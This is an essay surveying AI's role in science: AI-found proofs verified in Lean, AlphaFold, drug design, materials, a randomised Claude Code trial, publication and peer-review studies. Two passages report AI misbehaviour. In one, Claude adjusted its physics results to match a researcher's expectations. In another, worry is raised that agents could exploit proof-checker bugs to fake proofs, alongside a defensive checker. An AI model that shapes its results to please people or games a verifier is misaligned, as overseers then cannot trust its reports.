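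On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of another of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis. A standard formula estimates that there are 78,628 prime numbers below one million, and the true count is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis implies that, as the upper limit increases, this error grows only slightly faster than the limit's square root.

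Hardly anyone expected this so soon. Williams notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. A panel of forecasters with good records had given a 10 percent chance that another of the seven problems would be solved by the end of the year.

Famous problems are a biased sample, as are the famous discoveries in Krauss's study of scientific tools. OpenAI's release of 6 October is more informative because the company also disclosed how many problems its model had tried. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting 722 papers into 372 groups. If each group counts as one problem solved or advanced, the success rate was about 9 percent.

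Most of these results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of the chatbot. That estimate leaves out the computing spent on failures. OpenAI also chose the problems, so the success rate is not a reliable guide to open problems in general. Even so, a mathematician who made progress on one in eleven of the open problems they tried would have an extraordinary career.

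### The permanent of a matrix

Three days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved a conjecture called VP ≠ VNP, which is easier to explain than its name suggests. A matrix is a grid of numbers. Mathematicians calculate two quantities from a square matrix, the determinant and the permanent, in almost the same way. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, uses the matrix with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9. There are six ways to choose three of its numbers so that each row and each column supplies one. Multiplying each set of three gives six products, such as 1 × 5 × 9 = 45, and the two quantities combine these products differently:

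determinant = 45 + 84 + 96 − 105 − 72 − 48 = 0

permanent = 45 + 84 + 96 + 105 + 72 + 48 = 450

The permanent of a matrix is the same sum of products as the determinant, but without the minus signs. Writing out every product is impractical for larger matrices, since a matrix with 20 rows has more than two billion billion of them. The minus signs allow a shortcut for the determinant, which takes only about 5,000 steps for 20 rows. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and the number of steps in the best known methods roughly doubles with each extra row.

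In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no such shortcut is possible using only addition and multiplication. The new proofs show that he was right for ordinary numbers. The number of steps must grow faster than any fixed power of the number of rows. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the growth rate established by the proofs is well short of doubling with each added row, so the number of steps may not have to grow that fast.

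The result, VP ≠ VNP, is a simpler relative of the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. It does not settle P versus NP because it covers only computation by addition and multiplication, and computers can do other things, such as examine individual digits. Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks P versus NP still needs new methods, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026).

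### What people contributed and what computers checked

The amount of human help varied widely. Alpöge worked with Claude for months. By his own account, he suggested combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and Claude then did much of the hardest work in areas of mathematics he did not know well. Faisal (2026) writes in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an internal version of Claude found the proof, wrote the paper and produced a version that a computer could check, while Anthropic's staff helped to improve the presentation.

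Claude had already obtained a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis in August. Scientific American reported that it tried 650 ideas that failed and assigned 60 agents to check its work, while Anthropic's staff mostly told it to keep going. The mathematician James Maynard saw "no pathway" from those methods to the full hypothesis. He was judging the methods, not AI in general, but Alpöge's proof came only three months later.

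That proof is 17 million lines long, so nobody could have checked it by reading. Alpöge wrote it in Lean, a programming language for stating mathematical arguments so precisely that a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks, most of which volunteers completed within about a day:

1. Experts had already examined the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.
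2. Dozens of people ran the code on their own computers without errors.
3. Two programs confirmed that the code proves exactly this statement and not a similar one that is easier to prove.
4. Several independently written programs checked every step of the proof.

The fourth check guards against bugs in Lean itself. During 2026, AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and some people worried that an agent might exploit one instead of finding a real proof. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has never seen an agent try this without being asked to. He still built a checker that comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false proof, and the volunteers used it on the Riemann hypothesis.

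These checks are stricter than any journal's, but they cover only the Lean code. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. In such a case, the theorem can be correct, but people who read the paper study an argument that the computer did not check.

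### Correct but not yet understood

OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for most of her career, found the paper "impossible to read" without help from AI. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quotes her in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) and adds that people seemed to understand almost none of the new proofs.

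In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson compares the current moment to Galileo's first use of the telescope and Leeuwenhoek's first use of the microscope. The telescope changed its field far sooner than the microscope did, so the comparison doesn't show how quickly AI might change science.

Mathematicians care about this because they value a famous problem largely for the ideas they hope to find while solving it. Tao argued in September that an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could hold the field back if it "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". He also thought a solution would do little to improve weather or climate forecasts, since scientists already know from experience how well their fluid simulations work.

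Some results in computer science concern more practical problems. Computers multiply matrices constantly, including when they run AI models, and OpenAI has found exactly how the work of multiplying two matrices grows as they become extremely large. The result may not speed up any real program, though, because earlier methods that were better for extremely large matrices have usually been slower at the sizes people use.

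### AlphaFold and what biologists did with it

AI's most famous success in biology came in 2020 at CASP, a competition held every two years to predict the shapes of proteins that scientists have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regarded anything above about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. In 2022 Google DeepMind released AlphaFold's predictions for more than 200 million proteins. By then scientists had measured about 200,000 structures, often spending months or years on each.

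These predictions have led to discoveries. Andrea Pauli's laboratory in Vienna wanted to know how a sperm attaches to an egg. AlphaFold predicted that three proteins on the sperm join together, including one that nobody had linked to the other two. In a 2024 paper in *Cell*, the group confirmed the prediction with experiments in fish and human cells, which required the same kind of work as before AlphaFold.

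In November 2025 Google DeepMind reported an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, a group that studies innovation policy, which found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 to predict protein structures also measured more of them. These researchers had submitted over 40 percent more new measured structures, which were more likely to differ from known ones.

One reason is that AlphaFold makes the measurements easier. X-ray data give only part of the information needed to work out a structure, so scientists start from a guess, and AlphaFold's prediction is often a good one. However, AlphaFold probably doesn't account for all of the 40 percent. Laboratories that adopted it early may already have been growing faster, and this kind of comparison can't fully separate that growth from AlphaFold's effect. More structures also don't necessarily lead to more medicines or a better understanding of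 disease.

### Drugs designed with AI

Companies began testing AI-designed drugs in people around 2020. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the results through 2023 in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). In the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 drugs succeeded, well above the usual rate. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about average. Because the second-phase count covers only ten drugs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent.

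The pattern makes sense if AI is better at designing molecules than at finding what causes a disease. Chemists have measured the properties of huge numbers of molecules, including whether they dissolve or harm the liver, and a model can learn from those measurements. There is much less data on what happens in patients when a drug blocks a particular protein.

Insilico Medicine's drug rentosertib, for a lung-scarring disease, is the most interesting test so far because AI helped choose both the molecule and the protein it targets. In a trial of 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. This is encouraging, but each of these groups had fewer than 20 people, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts years.

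Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that came out of a collaboration using physics simulations and machine learning, has got further. In December 2025 its owner, Takeda, reported success in two large final-stage trials. By the end of that year, regulators had not approved any drug that AI had designed from the start. Trials take about ten years, so the lack of approvals is weak evidence about whether AI-designed drugs work.

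### Physics, weather and materials

In theoretical physics, GPT-5.2's formula for gluons was an early success, but other work has needed more supervision. The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz described in early 2026 how he guided Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation about particle collisions. He chose a well-defined problem of the kind he would give a second-year graduate student. The work took two weeks instead of perhaps a year. But Claude sometimes adjusted its results to match what he expected, and he could catch this only because he knew the subject well.

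AI has also changed weather forecasting, by improving predictions rather than discovering new laws. Google DeepMind trained a model called GraphCast on 39 years of past weather. In tests published in *Science* in 2023, GraphCast beat the leading conventional system on 90 percent of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. It still relied on the conventional system to work out the initial state of the atmosphere.

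AI's record is weakest in materials science. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its model GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of which should be stable. Other scientists had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of the predictions in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known materials, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use.

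The dispute is partly about what counts as a discovery. Google DeepMind presented GNoME's list of predicted stable crystals as a huge expansion of the materials known to humanity, but most chemists would not call a material known until somebody has made it. The predictions could still be correct, and the list could help chemists decide where to look.

### Which problems suit AI

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, has suggested that a problem suits AI if it has an enormous number of possible answers, a clear objective, and plenty of data or an accurate simulator to learn from. Protein folding fits this "Hassabis hypothesis" very well. A protein could fold into an enormous number of shapes, the objective was to match the shape measured in experiments, and biologists had spent 50 years collecting examples.

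Mathematics fits too, though slightly differently. The number of possible arguments is unlimited, and the objective is a proof that Lean accepts. Because Lean can check any attempt, an AI company can produce as much training data as its computing power allows.

GNoME counts against the hypothesis, because it had all three features and its results still disappointed many chemists. Its clear objective was to find crystals that a simulation would classify as stable, but chemists wanted materials they could make and use. Scannell and Bosley found the same weakness in the laboratory tests that drug companies use. Hassabis's second condition should therefore require an objective that is both clear and close to what people want.

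A simpler explanation for the pattern is that AI does best where people can check its answers quickly. The table lists the examples roughly in order of how long a check takes.

| Task | How people check an answer | What AI had achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Run a proof checker, often within a day | Proofs of several of the most famous open problems |
| Forecasting the weather | Wait a few days | More accurate forecasts, produced much faster |
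| Calculating a result in physics | An expert works through it, over days or weeks | New results, some under close supervision |
| Predicting a protein's shape | Measure it, which can take months | Predictions for over 200 million proteins |
| Finding a useful material | Make it and test it, over months or years | Many candidates, few confirmed as useful |
| Designing a drug | Run clinical trials for about ten years | Good early results, no approvals by the end of 2025 |

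The order broadly matches how much AI has achieved, with protein shapes as the main exception. Measuring a new protein's shape is slow, but AlphaFold's developers could test their model against thousands of structures that other people had already measured. They did not have to pay for those measurements, which suggests that progress depends on how much checking costs the people building the model. Governments could therefore pay for large collections of measurements in other fields before anyone knows which model will need them.

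Easy checking can't be the whole explanation. Lean has existed since 2013, and AI proved nothing important with it for most of that time, so the models also had to become much better. OpenAI's model still failed on about nine in ten of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI tried, even though all were in mathematics, where a correct proof is easy to confirm. Mathematics also has other advantages. It needs no physical work, almost all its results are written down, and AI companies have spent heavily on it, partly because success there is easy to demonstrate.

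Williams also raises the possibility that the ability to solve the hardest mathematical problems may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and programming. The scientific results in the table do not rule this out, because most came from specialised models, not the language models that proved the theorems. A series of important discoveries by a language model in a field where results are hard to check, such as ecology, would be much stronger evidence against this possibility.

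Checks also apply only to questions somebody has already asked. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, De Toffoli and Duede asked in *After Math* (2026) whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people have said of chess and Go. Chess has fixed rules and a fixed aim, but mathematicians keep inventing new objects to study. People still have to decide whether a theorem was worth proving, even after Lean confirms that it is true.

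### Science without understanding

The economics writer Noah Smith is much more optimistic about the fields at the bottom of the table. In his 2023 essay *The Third Magic*, he argued that science has worked by finding simple laws, and that some subjects, such as language and perhaps much of society, may not have any. He thinks AI can still predict and control such things by learning from enormous amounts of data, and he compares this change to the arrival of writing and of science. If he is right, AI could advance the fields where older methods have made the least progress.

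AlphaFold and GraphCast both support Smith's argument. AlphaFold, for example, predicts how proteins fold without providing a simple law of folding. But both models learned from records that scientists had collected for decades with the help of theories about X-rays and the atmosphere. Many of the subjects Smith has in mind lack records of that quality, and a prediction about society can become false by changing how people behave.

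The strongest reply is close to Tao's worry about the Navier–Stokes problem. Scientists use explanations to decide what to study next, so a field that collects correct answers it can't explain may run out of good questions. This objection is serious, but people may later come to understand a proof that nobody understands today. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results by how far people had digested them. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only as Lean code. The most digested was a result about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Its three human authors had already turned it into a proof that other mathematicians can read.

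## Whether scientists who use AI produce more knowledge or only more papers

Most scientists who use AI do so to clean data, look things up and improve their drafts, and it is hard to tell how much this adds to discovery. Studies that compare scientists who chose to use AI with those who did not usually find large differences in output, but a randomised trial found much smaller ones.

### The randomised trial

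Scientists who take up AI early may be more ambitious, better funded or more technically skilled than their colleagues, and any of these differences could explain why they publish more. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the tool at random. Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers ran such a trial with Claude Code, and Anthropic published it on 7 December 2026. *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they describe it as the first randomised test of how sustained access to an AI tool affects researchers' own work.

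*클로드 코드 받은 연구자, 프로젝트는 14% 늘었지만 논문 성과는 뚜렷한 차이 없었다* (송, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,208 social scientists who work with numerical data at American and Canadian universities. The research team tracked the 248 who already used coding agents separately and randomly assigned the other 960 by department. In this second group, 400 received a tutorial and two months of Claude Code, worth about $200, and 560 served as controls.

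The table compares both groups of users with the controls over six months, after adjusting for differences in background and earlier output.

| Outcome | Given Claude Code at random | Already using coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Projects started | 14% more | 24% more |
| Papers posted or submitted | 3.5% more | 27% more |
| Quality score | 0.02 standard deviations higher | 0.28 standard deviations higher |
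| Estimated effort behind each paper | 0.05 standard deviations higher | 0.24 standard deviations higher |

People who got Claude Code started more projects, but the difference in papers was too small to distinguish from chance. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 6.4 percent fewer papers to 14.5 percent more. The quality scores came from another Claude model, Opus 5.5, which might be expected to favour work done with Claude. It found no clear difference between the groups even so. (A gain of 0.28 standard deviations, by comparison, would lift an average paper to about the 61st percentile.)

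The most likely explanation is that Claude Code helped with steps that were not holding most researchers back. Those who got it used AI more for cleaning data, running analyses and checking whether results held under different assumptions. But among researchers who did not use coding agents, 56 percent said getting data was at least a moderate constraint, 49 percent said the same of writing, and only 34 percent said it of data cleaning and coding. In the Claude Code group, 55 percent said coding had become faster or easier, and 6 percent said they had more time to think or write.

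Another result fits this explanation. Access to Claude Code raised the number of papers by 23.6 percent among people who had spent more time coding than writing before the trial. The team had not planned this comparison, and anyone who checks enough subgroups will find a large effect by chance, so the result needs to be confirmed in another trial.

### What the trial leaves open

The extra projects may still lead to extra papers, since someone who began a project in March could hardly have finished the paper by September. But this applies only to new projects. Most researchers also had older ones under way, and the trial counted revised papers that they sent back to journals. Faster coding could have helped them finish some of that work sooner, within the six months.

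The averages also include many people who made little use of the tool. By the end, 46 percent of the Claude Code group used coding agents regularly, but so did 27 percent of the controls. Access had therefore turned only about 19 people in every 100 into regular users. If the whole effect on papers came from those 19, the gain for each of them would be about five times the average:

3.5 percent ÷ 0.19 = about 18 percent more papers

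The confidence interval would widen by the same factor, to between 34 percent fewer papers and 76 percent more. This calculation exaggerates the effect if people who stopped after the free months had also benefited. But it shows why the trial can't rule out a large benefit for heavy users of an agent.

The trial measured what an agent adds for researchers who could already use chatbots, not the effect of AI compared with no AI. A quarter of the control group had used some kind of AI to clean data for a recent paper, and about a third had used it for analysis.

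In *Anthropic 最新研究*, 郑佳美 (2026) reports that access to Claude Code raised the use of coding agents by about 0.9 hours a day, and that each extra three hours of use a day was associated with roughly one more project over the six months. That comes to about three additional projects for every ten people who got access. Participants reported their own projects and papers, and some may have counted an afternoon's exploration as a project because the agent made it so easy to start.

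MIT's business school paid for the trial, and Anthropic supplied the accounts. Massenkoff works for Anthropic, and Wilmers took a paid job there during the trial. These ties would be more worrying if the main result had been favorable to Anthropic's product.

### Why early adopters look so productive

The people who already used coding agents produced 27 percent more papers than the controls, but such a gap can arise even if a tool does nothing, provided that prolific researchers are more likely to adopt it. Suppose that half the researchers in a department write four papers a year and the other half write two. Three quarters of the prolific researchers adopt the tool, but only one quarter of the others do. The adopters then average 3.5 papers a year and everyone else 2.5, a gap of 40 percent.

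Economists call this selection, and Lyttelton and his co-authors think it explains at least part of the early adopters' lead. The agents may explain some of it too, since the early adopters had more practice and used AI in more parts of their work, including the early stages of a project. The trial cannot separate the two explanations because nobody assigned them to their group at random.

In May 2025 MIT disavowed a study that had seemed to offer better evidence, saying it had "no confidence in the veracity of the research" and asking for the paper's withdrawal. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, had reported in November 2024 that a large company introduced an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists in random order, and that those who had it discovered 44 percent more materials. Leading economists praised the paper, and many others cited it. This is the study that Baily and colleagues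 removed from their own paper. The result was attractive partly because the supposed random order seemed to rule out the possibility that more productive scientists were simply more likely to use the tool. Readers had no way to inspect the company's data.

### What scientists say about their own work

Codreanu and colleagues asked more than 600 scientists how much time AI saves them. The average answer was nearly seven hours a week, and the scientists said they put most of this time back into research. Nearly half used AI every day.

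People are not very good at judging such savings. In 2025 the evaluation group METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 experienced programmers. The programmers took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them 20 percent faster. The study was small and its tools are now out of date, so today's scientists may well be saving time. Still, the result is a reason to treat the seven hours as a measure of how helpful AI feels rather than of time saved.

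Scientists in the same survey reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. One possible explanation is that AI gives them more good ideas than their laboratories can test. Another is that it gives them plausible ideas that are not worth testing. The survey can't show which is correct. The scientists also reported a shift towards safer questions and substantial time spent checking AI's output, but they reported more insights from other fields too.

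Liao and colleagues examined over half a million messages from academics on a special ChatGPT plan, so they did not have to rely only on what scientists remembered. The academics mostly wanted help with reading and writing. After about a third of requests, they asked for a clarification, a check or a change, and they did so more often when the work needed greater expertise. This is some evidence that they were not simply accepting ChatGPT's answers.

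In an accompanying survey, 98 percent of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, which is not surprising because they had signed up for an AI service for researchers. Their most common reason was that AI helps them complete research tasks faster, but the trial suggests that discovery requires more than that.

### More papers from scientists who write with AI

Publication records cover far more scientists than any trial or survey, but researchers who use these records have to infer which scientists used AI. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) inferred this from the wording of abstracts. They used an OpenAI model to rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and noted how the wording changed. They then looked for the same changes in 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before journal review) from January 2018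 to June 2024.

They dated each author's adoption from the first abstract with these signs, and compared how often adopters and similar non-adopters posted papers before and after that date. Adopters' output rose by 36 percent on arXiv, which mainly covers physics, mathematics and computing, by 53 percent on the biology site bioRxiv and by 60 percent on the social science site SSRN.

The rise was largest, up to 89 percent, for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. It was between 24 and 46 percent for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. This makes sense if language models mostly save time on writing in English. If a chemist has a sound result but struggles to describe it in a second language, an extra paper can add to knowledge because it lets other people read about the result.

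These figures are far above the 3.5 percent in the randomised trial. Part of the difference could be real, since Kusumegi and colleagues studied help with writing and the trial tested an agent that people mainly used for coding. Selection probably explains some of it too. The method also tends to date adoption to a busy period, because an author who posts five papers in a year gives the detector five chances to find signs of AI. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that adoption may depend on productivity, and do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

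Among papers written without AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to appear later in a journal or at a conference, but among papers written with AI, they were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a 2024 machine learning conference followed the same pattern. Readers can therefore no longer rely on polished writing as a rough sign of careful work, though this does not mean that papers written with AI are worse on average.

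### Narrower topics or more creative combinations

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied AI as a research method, mostly in the period before language models. For *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, later published in *Nature*, they trained a model to identify from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. The model identified about 311,000 such papers among 41.3 million in six natural sciences, dating from 1980 to 2025.

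Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it began leading projects after an average of 7.3 years, compared with 8.7 for those who did not. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, so they argue that AI caused some of it. But those scientists may still have differed later in ambition or funding, and a threefold difference is too large to attribute mainly to AI when most of those who used it did so only occasionally.

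The study also compared the range of topics covered by papers that used AI and papers that did not. It used a language model to represent each paper as a point in a space where similar papers lie close together, then measured how much of this space equal-sized samples of papers covered. Papers that used AI covered 4.63 percent less, and the difference appeared in more than 70 percent of over two hundred subfields. Scientists who built on papers that used AI also engaged with one another 22 percent less. AI was most common where data were plentiful, which suggests that scientists were moving towards questions AI could already help to answer.

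This finding calls for caution because papers that use neural networks share a vocabulary, which may bring their points closer together even if they deal with different problems. Papers that all used electron microscopes might look narrow beside everything else for the same reason. AI papers also made up only 0.75 percent of the total, so a slightly smaller range among them is little evidence of whether science as a whole has narrowed. It would matter much more if most scientists started to use AI in the same way.

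Language models may have the opposite effect on what scientists read. Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. Kusumegi and colleagues found that after that, people who reached arXiv through Bing looked at a wider range of work than people who came through Google, including more books and more papers with few citations. Scientists who wrote with AI also cited slightly newer and less famous work. Both studies can be right, because scientists can read more widely while choosing problems with plenty of data.

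Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) tried to measure originality more directly in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* They studied more than a million papers from 2004 to 2024 and counted a paper as creative if it was novel and well cited. They measured novelty in two ways, by unusual combinations of earlier work and by new phrases. Depending on the measure, papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to be in the most creative tenth. If an ordinary paper has about a 10 percent chance, that is roughly one and a half to two times the usual rate.

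Scientists who applied ready-made AI tools were more likely to combine earlier work in unusual ways, while those who adapted a model to their own problem were more likely to introduce new terms. Ding and colleagues infer that ready-made AI mainly helps people search among existing ideas.

Unusual combinations of cited fields are an imperfect measure of creativity, because a biologist who uses a neural network will cite both biology and computer science whether or not the idea is good. Citations may also reflect fashion. In *Translating AI into scientific impact*, Tan, Chen and Bu (2026) found that papers outside computer science that cited AI research usually attracted more citations, but that the advantage varied greatly between fields. The advantage was proportionally largest at institutions with a middling record in AI. If citations measured only the quality of the work, one might expect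 the strongest AI institutions to gain the most.

These studies are a limited guide to the AI agents of 2026. The preprint data end in June 2024, and no paper written with ChatGPT is old enough for the ten-year citation count that Ding and colleagues use. A more recent study, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), covers a decade of scientific writing and concludes that the effect on research as a whole "remains limited". Its evidence is the language of papers, which can change independently of the science. In *Generative AI and the future of scientometrics*, Lepori, Andersen and Donnay (2025) warn that AI-written text may distort several of the usual measures, including authorship, vocabulary and references.

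### The argument that AI could slow science

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded from rising output and flat progress that science already produces more papers than it can absorb. Their July 2025 essay, *Could AI Slow Science?*, compares using AI to write more papers to adding lanes to a road when the delay is at a tollbooth.

In a 2021 study, Johan Chu and James Evans analysed 1.8 billion citations and found that as a field grows, a few established papers take a larger share of them. In electrical engineering, the top 0.1 percent of papers received 1.5 percent of citations when researchers published about 10,000 papers a year, and 5.7 percent when they published 100,000. Researchers with too much to read seem to fall back on well-known work, which makes it harder for a new idea to replace an old one. If AI doubled the number of papers, it could make this worse even if every extra paper were sound.

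Many of the additional papers would not be sound. Kapoor and Narayanan collected 294 papers in 17 fields in which information from the training data had leaked into the tests of machine learning models, making the models look more accurate than they were. They also worry that good predictions can keep scientists using a bad theory. Astronomers improved the Earth-centred model for centuries by adding circles to it, and a neural network might have predicted the planets' positions so well that nobody saw a need for Copernicus's Sun-centred model.

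One reply is that the slowdown itself is uncertain, because disruption scores are disputed. Another is that AI may also ease the bottleneck. A language model can read everything in a field, and the Bing results suggest that it leads people away from the most famous papers, whereas Chu and Evans found that crowded fields push attention towards them. Some of the best results also spread without much reading. For example, biologists can use a protein structure from AlphaFold without studying a paper about it.

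The argument is strongest in fields where somebody has to read a paper closely before anyone can use it, such as much of social science and medicine. It is not evidence that AI has already slowed science. Narayanan and Kapoor presented it as a risk that universities and funders could reduce by rewarding scientists for something other than how many papers they publish.

### Who checks the extra papers

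Peer review relies on other researchers, usually unpaid, to judge a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. The machine learning conference that Kusumegi and colleagues studied received 7,243 submissions in 2024 and about 19,500 for 2026. The boom in AI research accounts for much of this growth, so the conference is an extreme case, but its reviewers still had to judge the additional papers.

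Many reviewers turned to AI. *Nature* reported in November 2025 that Pangram Labs, which makes software that detects AI-written text, had examined about 75,800 reviews for the 2026 conference and judged 21 percent to be entirely AI-generated. Such software makes mistakes, but even if the true share were half that, thousands of the reviews would be AI-generated. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that overworked editors will rely more on an author's reputation or university. That would undo some of the benefit AI brings to lesser-known scientists and those who write in a second language.

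Code is also becoming harder to check. Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones (2026), in *AI is writing more research code Who is reviewing it?*, gave AI agents the test that their team at the World Bank uses to hire research assistants. The agents scored between 77 and 81 percent, but their code was complex, and it was unclear why they had made particular choices in the analysis. A reviewer who can't follow those choices may have to redo the work.

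AI can do some of this checking, and much faster than people can. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a language model rerun the calculations behind published economics articles, using 4,452 publicly shared sets of data and code. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. A discrepancy may be as small as a rounding error, and someone still has to decide which ones matter, but no journal could have paid people to repeat so many calculations. Most of these articles appeared before researchers had coding agents, and human authors and reviewers had missed the discrepancies.

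AI can also help human reviewers without replacing them. In a 2025 test, the organisers of the same machine learning conference had a language model send reviewers suggestions on more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews, for example asking them to make a vague criticism more specific. About 27 percent of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews.

### Illusions of understanding

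The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett raised a different concern in *Nature* in 2024. They argued that AI could lead to a kind of science in which "we produce more but understand less", even if its answers are accurate. They describe three illusions that scientists who rely on AI may develop:

- **Explanatory depth:** they believe they understand something better than they do, because a tool they trust has explained or predicted it.
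- **Exploratory breadth:** they believe they are considering every possible hypothesis, when they are considering only those that AI can help to test.
- **Objectivity:** they believe that AI has no point of view, when it reflects the views in its training data and those of the people who built it.

The narrower topics that Hao and colleagues found fit an illusion of exploratory breadth, although the study did not ask scientists what they believed. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested something closer to the other two illusions. They asked 50 specialists in cause and effect to analyse data with a coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. The analysis involved four decisions on which experts could reasonably disagree. For each one, a coin flip determined which option the agent would argue for, and the specialists did not know this.

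They chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if it had no influence. Yet more than half felt the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent.

Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. A persuasive human colleague might have had a similar effect, but the experiment did not test this. Scientists also depend on instruments, statistical methods and other people's expertise that they do not fully understand, and science has advanced anyway.

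Thousands of research teams may use the same AI model, whereas a human colleague usually advises only one. If the model consistently favours one method where experts could reasonably disagree, those teams may reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. Researchers could guard against this by rerunning an analysis with an agent prompted to defend a different method, and reporting whether the result changes.

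## Whether AI is too unlike earlier technologies for history to be a guide

People who expect AI to change science quickly can accept everything in the record of steam, electricity and the microscope. They reply that AI is a different kind of invention. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Earlier technologies extended people's muscles, senses or memory, whereas AI does the reasoning itself.
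2. Reasoning is what limits the speed of research.
3. AI can supply its own complements, by writing software, redesigning work and improving itself.
4. The delays that held back earlier technologies therefore do not apply to AI.

If the three premises are only partly true, the delays would shrink but not disappear.

### Whether AI does the reasoning

AI differs less sharply from earlier technologies than the argument requires. Until the 1940s a "computer" was usually a person who calculated for a living, and machines have since taken over nearly all of that work. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, treats AI as the latest stage in at least 200 years of automation. It points out that machines already help researchers analyse data, solve equations and sequence genes. If AI continues this process, the past two centuries are a reasonable guide to it.

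In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) grants that there is also a case for thinking that "this time is different", because automating intelligence arguably has broader effects than electricity did. The mathematics of 2026 strengthens that case, because no calculating machine ever did for its users what Claude did in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Proofs are unusually easy to check, however. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on easily checked tasks and what it can do on open-ended ones. When they tested whether leading agents could carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Reviewers also reject many papers by people, and agents are improving quickly, so this is weak evidence about the next few years. But the result is a reason not to assume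 that an AI that can prove theorems can also run a research programme.

The physicist and astrobiologist Sara Walker (2025), in *The Death Of The Scientist*, thinks the question depends on what science is, and that nobody has settled this. If science is a method of observation, hypothesis, testing and analysis, she writes, its automation "seems inevitable", because AI can already carry out many of these steps. But she doubts that such a method exists. She follows the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who argued in *Against Method* that no single method fits all of science. Scientists describe their work as following such a method mainly when they write it up for reviewers, and new methods tend to come after the discoveries they are supposed to explain.

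Her main example is AlphaFold. Many scientists consider protein folding unsolved, because AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape but does not explain the physics or the path the protein takes to reach it. It also works well only for proteins built from the 20 or so amino acids that life on Earth uses. Meteorites contain hundreds of others. A better algorithm would not help with those, because nobody has collected the data.

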